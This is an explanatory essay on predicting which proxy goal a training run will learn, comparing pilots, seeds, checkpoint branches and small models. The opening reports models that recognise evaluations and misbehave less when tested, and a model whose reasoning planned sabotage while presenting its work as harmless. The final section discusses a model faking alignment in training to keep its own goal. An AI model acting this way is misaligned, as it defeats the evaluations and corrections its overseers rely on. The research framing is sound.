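Suppose two checkpoints both misbehave 20% of the time when they treat a situation as real and 2% of the time when they recognise it as a test. If the earlier checkpoint recognises 10% of tests, it misbehaves in 18.2% of all tests. If the later one recognises 90%, it misbehaves in 3.8%. Measured misbehaviour falls by almost four-fifths, although the 20% and 2% rates have not changed.

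In 2025, Anthropic reported that a classifier had found possible signs that the final Claude Opus 4 recognized it was being evaluated in 5 of 414 transcripts, or about 1.2%. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The gap is large, but the two figures come from different tests and different ways of counting, so they don't measure a trend exactly.

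One remedy is to compare checkpoints only on transcripts where the model shows no sign of recognising a test. At a recognition rate of 96%, only about 17 of the 414 transcripts would remain. Those 17 would be unusual, since they would come from the scenarios that looked least like tests. The model may also have recognised a test in some of them without saying so.

The written reasoning isn't a reliable way to settle the matter either. AISI found that when Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage already in progress, its reasoning and actions disagreed in 65% of cases, with the model reasoning about sabotage but presenting its work as harmless. The figure was between 5% and 8% for two earlier Claude models.

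## The same run or a separate pilot: what a change of seed does

A pilot normally uses a different seed from the main run. If the seed helps determine which proxy a model learns, even a carefully tested pilot can point to the wrong one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 maze agents and found that changing only the seed could change which object an agent preferred.

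### One maze, many seeds

They started from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes replaced that line with a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent generally went to the gem, which matched its old goal in colour but not in shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek used smaller mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. This let them train 100 agents that differed only in seed and test each on the same 1,000 new mazes. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when one object was invisible, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

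When the test used a red line, most agents preferred the yellow gem, though several had no preference. When it used a green line, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. On black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, although many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much of the apparent difference between seeds that favour colour and seeds that favour shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice between two grids, a proxy that few designers would have listed.

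Suppose a share p of seeds leads to one proxy and the rest lead to another. A pilot and a main run with independent seeds then end up with the same proxy with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If a fraction p of seeds lead to one proxy and the rest lead to another, a pilot with a different seed learns the same proxy as the main run with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. More pilots give a better estimate of p, but they can't show which proxy the main run will learn. The estimate also improves slowly. If ten pilots all learn the same proxy, up to 26% of seeds could still lead to another one, at the 95% confidence level.

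Rare outcomes are much harder to find. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A designer would need about 1,500 pilots for a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 500 runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether developers should look for signs of such outliers early in the training of the largest models. Checkpoints have a clear advantage over pilots here, because only the main run's own checkpoints can show that it is the outlier.

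### The same scores, different rules

Language researchers had run into this problem earlier. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset for training models to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

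On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The conflict test used pairs of sentences that share the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that uses shared words as a proxy for implication will answer that it does. The copies scored between 0% and 66% on these swaps of subject and object.

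Two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the ordinary examples on average, so comparing a pilot's ordinary answers with the main model's would hardly have helped. All the copies started from the same pretrained network, so starting the pilot from it would not have been enough either. But the large differences were confined to one of the six main categories of conflict test, and scores in the other five were reasonably consistent. One pilot may therefore predict some proxies well and others badly, and finding out which requires pilots with several seeds.

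### Runs that never settle

The training data partly determine how much the seed matters. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", because "does" belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and produces "Doesn't". Both rules gave the same answer for every question in the training data. The conflict test used only sentences like the unicorn one, so a model that followed the correct rule would score 100%, and one that followed the simpler rule would score 0%.

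The models were also trained to copy statements, and the choice of statements influenced which rule they learned. When no statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" above, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the correct rule. When every statement had such a clause, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. In both cases, a pilot with almost any seed would have predicted the outcome well.

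With a mixture of statements, the result depended on the seed. Some runs settled on the correct rule and scored 100%, others settled on the simpler rule and scored 0%, and the rest went on swinging between high and low scores. The training loss and ordinary accuracy were stable and much the same for every seed, so neither gave any warning. Qin and colleagues measured the swings by testing a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and calculating the *total variation*,

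TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|,

the average change in the conflict score from one checkpoint to the next. The runs in this table are invented.

| Run | Conflict scores at six checkpoints in a row | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Settled on the simpler rule | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0%, 1%, 0% | 0.8 points |
| Switching once | 0%, 0%, 5%, 95%, 100%, 100% | 20 points |
| Unsettled | 20%, 70%, 35%, 80%, 30%, 60% | 42 points |

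A designer who tested only the third checkpoint of the unsettled run would find a score of 35% and might conclude that the model mostly used the simpler rule, but the neighbouring checkpoints show that this would be premature. Large swings in the score mean that a checkpoint is too early to support a forecast, and a designer can detect them by repeating the test on just a few closely spaced checkpoints. In some of these runs, though, no later checkpoint would have been better, because the score was still swinging when training ended after 300,000 steps.

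The average should cover only recent checkpoints, because a single clean switch from 0% to 100% adds just 0.67 points to an average over all 150 checkpoints of a full run, which is easy to overlook.

A steady score also doesn't guarantee that a model has settled on a rule. When the copied statements had fewer than five different grammatical structures, the models became stable by memorising those structures, without learning to apply either rule generally. With 5 to 20 structures they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably learned a rule. Even then, a model with a steady score could switch later, as happened with the transformer that suddenly learned to add. Qin and colleagues caution that their findings come from artificial grammar and may not carry over to larger models.

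### Branching from a checkpoint

A designer can find out how much an early checkpoint has already determined by copying it and continuing the run more than once. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this with image classifiers. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies and trained both to the end with the images in different random orders. Then they tested a series of networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two finished copies, W₁ and W₂. With E for the error rate, they defined the *instability* of the checkpoint as

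max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)],

where α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the finished copies have error rates of 8% and 9%, and the worst network between them has 30%. The instability is 30 − 8.5 = 21.5 points, so a barrier of bad networks separates the two solutions. If the instability is below 2 points, the copies have ended in the same region.

When the copies separated at the start of training, all but the smallest networks ended in different regions, and error between them rose to the level of guessing. This changed early in training. On CIFAR-10, two standard networks became stable after 1.5% and 3% of their training. On the much larger ImageNet collection, stability took 16% and 20%. To test whether this was because later copies had less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues gave every pair of copies on CIFAR-10 a full-length run after the split. The instability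 did not change noticeably. *Model Merging*, a 2026 text on combining trained networks, still presents early stability as a finding about standard vision models.

Two copies in the same region have similar error rates on ordinary images, but they can rely on a proxy to different degrees. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found a link between a model's region and the rule it used, in McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models. There was usually a barrier of higher loss between a model that did well on the word-overlap conflict test and one that did badly, but there was none between two models that both did well or both did badly. Fine-tuning had therefore led copies of one pretrained network into separate regions, and the region a model was in helped to predict which rule it used.

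Juneja and colleagues also followed models during fine-tuning on a second task, which was to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the edge of the group that relied on word overlap sometimes drifted towards the better group, while those near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it. They suggest that the final rule may be predictable early. By this account, a proxy can be entrenched in some runs but not in others at the same training step.

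To forecast the proxy, a designer can run each copy through the conflict tests and skip the line between the copies. If all the copies finish with the proxy seen at the checkpoint, later random choices probably make little difference. If they all switch to another rule, the data are probably driving the change, and the checkpoint alone would have misled the designer. If only some switch, the checkpoint came too early to predict which proxy the model would finally learn.

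Comparing the copies with runs from fresh seeds shows how much the early steps contributed. If conflict scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across fresh seeds but only 3 points across copies of one checkpoint, the variances are 225 and 9, so about 96% of the variation was settled by the checkpoint. But a few copies can't establish this. If one continuation in five would end with a different proxy, three copies will still all agree 52% of the time.

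### Small models and short runs as forecasters

The best direct comparisons of forecasts that use little compute come from research on choosing training data. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained language models on 25 collections of text in 14 sizes, from 4 million weights to 1 billion. They measured how often a small model correctly predicts which of two collections will produce the better billion-weight model. Models with 150 million weights were right for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

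For the same amount of computing, a checkpoint from a larger model stopped partway was about as good a guide as a smaller pilot trained to the end. *EvoLM* cautions about the checkpoint's unfinished learning-rate schedule, but that matters less here because it can affect all the collections in a similar way.

Prediction accuracy also depended heavily on the test. A small fraction of the compute was enough to predict rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints from the billion-weight models themselves predicted rankings noticeably better than guessing. Some behaviour may therefore be impossible to forecast from a small pilot because the small model can't yet do the task.

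The study found that, at small scales, the probability a model gave to the right answer was often a better predictor than whether it chose that answer. On two sets of programming problems, using this probability raised the share of correct predictions from near guessing to about 80%. A designer of conflict tests could easily record the probability of the answer that the proxy favours, which may rise well before the model gives that answer.

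The learning rate of the small models can matter as much as their size, as Wang, Wu and colleagues found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025). They criticised *DataDecide* for using the same settings with every collection, because developers normally adjust them to suit the data. When they tuned the large models separately for each of 23 collections, small models with ordinary learning rates ranked the collections only moderately well, with rank correlations below 0.75. Cutting those learning rates to between a tenth and a hundredth of the usual value raised the correlations above 0.92.

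They explain this with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the test loss by roughly

−ηa + ½η²b,

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the test data and b measures the curvature of the loss in that direction. Suppose one collection has a = 2 and b = 10, and another has a = 1.5 and b = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.0195 and the second by 0.0149. At 0.2, the first lowers it by 0.20 and the second by 0.26, so the ranking reverses. A very small learning rate leaves only the first term, which ranks collections similarly in small and large models.

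With these low learning rates, the small runs could also stop early. After 3,000 of 11,000 steps, their rankings already had a correlation above 0.95 with those of the tuned large models. At step 1,000 the rankings were noticeably worse, apparently because the learning rate was still rising from zero. In a preliminary test, shortening this rise removed most of the problem. With ordinary learning rates, the rankings generally kept improving throughout training.

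Both studies forecast which data will produce the better model, but neither identifies a proxy. Two datasets can produce equally good models that rely on different proxies, just as McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT had nearly equal scores. A very low learning rate may even be a poor choice for a pilot meant to reveal proxies. Wang and colleagues found that it reduces the differences between seeds, which helps when ranking data but could hide variation the designer needs to see. A model whose weights have hardly changed may also not have learned the later proxies.

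Short runs don't always predict how full runs will rank either. In *Ranking Neural Checkpoints*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which of many pretrained image networks would do best after full fine-tuning on a new task. Fine-tuning each network for one or five epochs gave poor forecasts. Training a simple classifier on each network's existing features worked better, perhaps because it measured what the networks already encoded instead of how quickly their weights could change. SimHack, which forecast reward hacking in a larger model from runs of a small one, is closer to what a designer of proxy tests needs.

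### What the options cost

*DataDecide* uses a standard estimate that training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes 6ND arithmetic operations. Training a model with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A pilot with 150 million weights and 15 billion tokens takes 1.35 × 10¹⁹, or 2.25% as many. In the table, the main run also serves as one of the three branches, so only two require extra compute.

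| What the designer does | Training involved, as a share of the main run | Extra cost if the main run continues |
|---|---|---|
| Test the checkpoint at 5% | 5% | None |
| Train three branches from 5% to 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Train three branches from 5% to the end | 285% | 190% |
| Train one small pilot | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| Train ten small pilots with different seeds | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Train one full-sized pilot | 100% | 100% |

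Testing the checkpoint takes almost no extra compute if the run continues, but if the test reveals a bad proxy and the designer starts again, the first 5% of the run is wasted. The small pilot takes 2.25% of the run's compute whatever the result. If both were equally informative, the checkpoint would add less compute on average unless the chance of having to start again was above 45%. The designer can also use both, by identifying a possible late-appearing proxy from a finished pilot and then testing for it at each checkpoint of the main run.

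Short branches take little compute, but they show only what happens in the next few per cent of training. In the cheese grid, three branches from 5% to 10% would probably all have shown a mouse that drifted up and left, with no sign that it would later seek the corner and then the cheese. Complete branches would have shown both changes, but would have used the compute of almost two more full runs. For a large model, a designer could run complete branches on a small pilot and short ones on the main run. The pilot would show whether late changes are common, although they might come at different times in the larger model.

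### What early training leaves behind

Branches from one checkpoint share the same early history, so comparing them can't show whether a different history would have led to the same result. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested this in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* by blurring every CIFAR-10 image for the first part of training, then training the network on sharp images for 160 more epochs. The network largely recovered if they removed the blur within about 40 epochs. Blurring for longer than 40 to 60 epochs did lasting damage, with a final error rate up to three times as high as normal.

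The timing of the blur mattered as well as its length. A 40-epoch blur did most harm when it started around epoch 30, while accuracy was rising quickly, and little or none when it started late. Achille and colleagues found that the harm closely followed the *Fisher information*, which measures how much small changes to the weights alter the output. In an undisturbed run, the Fisher information rose steeply and then fell as accuracy levelled off. Measuring it might help a designer judge when a run's formative stage is over without damaging other runs.

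The kind of change mattered just as much. Networks recovered quickly after early training on upside-down images or with the labels swapped among classes. Even replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that networks trained on blurred images learned to treat fine detail as absent, whereas those trained on noise learned nothing about real images. A network that learns early to ignore part of its input may therefore be harder to correct than one that learns to link features to the wrong answers. This applies to proxies only by analogy, because the study measured accuracy rather than reliance on particular features. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found similar critical periods in networks like those Saxe and colleagues analysed, and traced them to the depth of the network and the structure of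 the data.

The training method strongly affects how much influence the starting weights keep. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of different overall size. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training images whatever the starting size, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training to 5,000 epochs hardly changed this gap. The gap was only 4.3 points with Adam and 4.0 with Muon, and it disappeared with SGD at a high learning rate combined with momentum, weight decay and varied images.

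Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong clock for measuring this kind of forgetting. For plain SGD they propose

(1/b) Σ ηₖ²,

where b is the batch size and ηₖ is the learning rate at step k. Raising the learning rate tenfold makes each step count 100 times as much. Doubling the batch size makes each step count half as much and also halves the number of steps in an epoch, so an epoch counts for only a quarter. When weight decay of strength λ does the forgetting, the clock is λ Σ ηₖ instead. Two checkpoints from epoch 10 could therefore have forgotten very different amounts of their starting conditions.

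Training can erase the effect of the starting weights' size and still reach different solutions from different seeds. Das and colleagues averaged over ten seeds at each size, so their measure leaves out the differences between seeds. Adam largely erased the effect of starting size in the image classifiers, but Qin and colleagues also trained with Adam, and their runs still ended with opposite grammar rules.

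### Whether early goals last

Researchers call training *path-dependent* if its result depends on what the model learned along the way, not only on the final balance of the data and the training pressures. If training is strongly path-dependent, an early checkpoint from the same run is better evidence than a pilot with another seed, because an early proxy tends to last and the pilot may have taken a different path. If training reaches the same solution whatever the model learned first, a finished pilot is the better guide, because an early checkpoint may show only a stage that every run passes through.

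Some alignment researchers, including Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger, have argued that early goals can shape what a model learns later. For example, a mouse that always heads for the corner rarely succeeds elsewhere, so it has few successes from which to learn a better goal. A more capable model might work out that it is in training and behave as its developers want in order to keep its own goal. There would then be no errors for training to correct, and the model's own choice of behaviour would entrench the goal.

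The idealised learner in singular learning theory has no path dependence, because the order of the data does not affect its beliefs. Real runs sometimes come close to this. In Qin and colleagues' grammar task, every seed ended with the wrong rule when the copied statements did not support the correct one. In Park and colleagues' work with photographs, networks with very different early histories all relied completely on texture after enough fine-tuning.

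Brown and Young's maze agents kept their early preferences, but nothing in their later training penalised those preferences. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT were probably in a similar position, because their training sentences did little to favour one rule over another.

A model that deliberately protected its goal could keep that goal even if training penalised it, since the penalty would apply only when the model chose to act on the goal. None of the small networks here could do this, so their convergence is weak evidence that a more capable model would converge too. If a model that protected its goal had formed it before it could recognise training or tests, a conflict test on an early checkpoint might reveal the goal even though the finished model passed.
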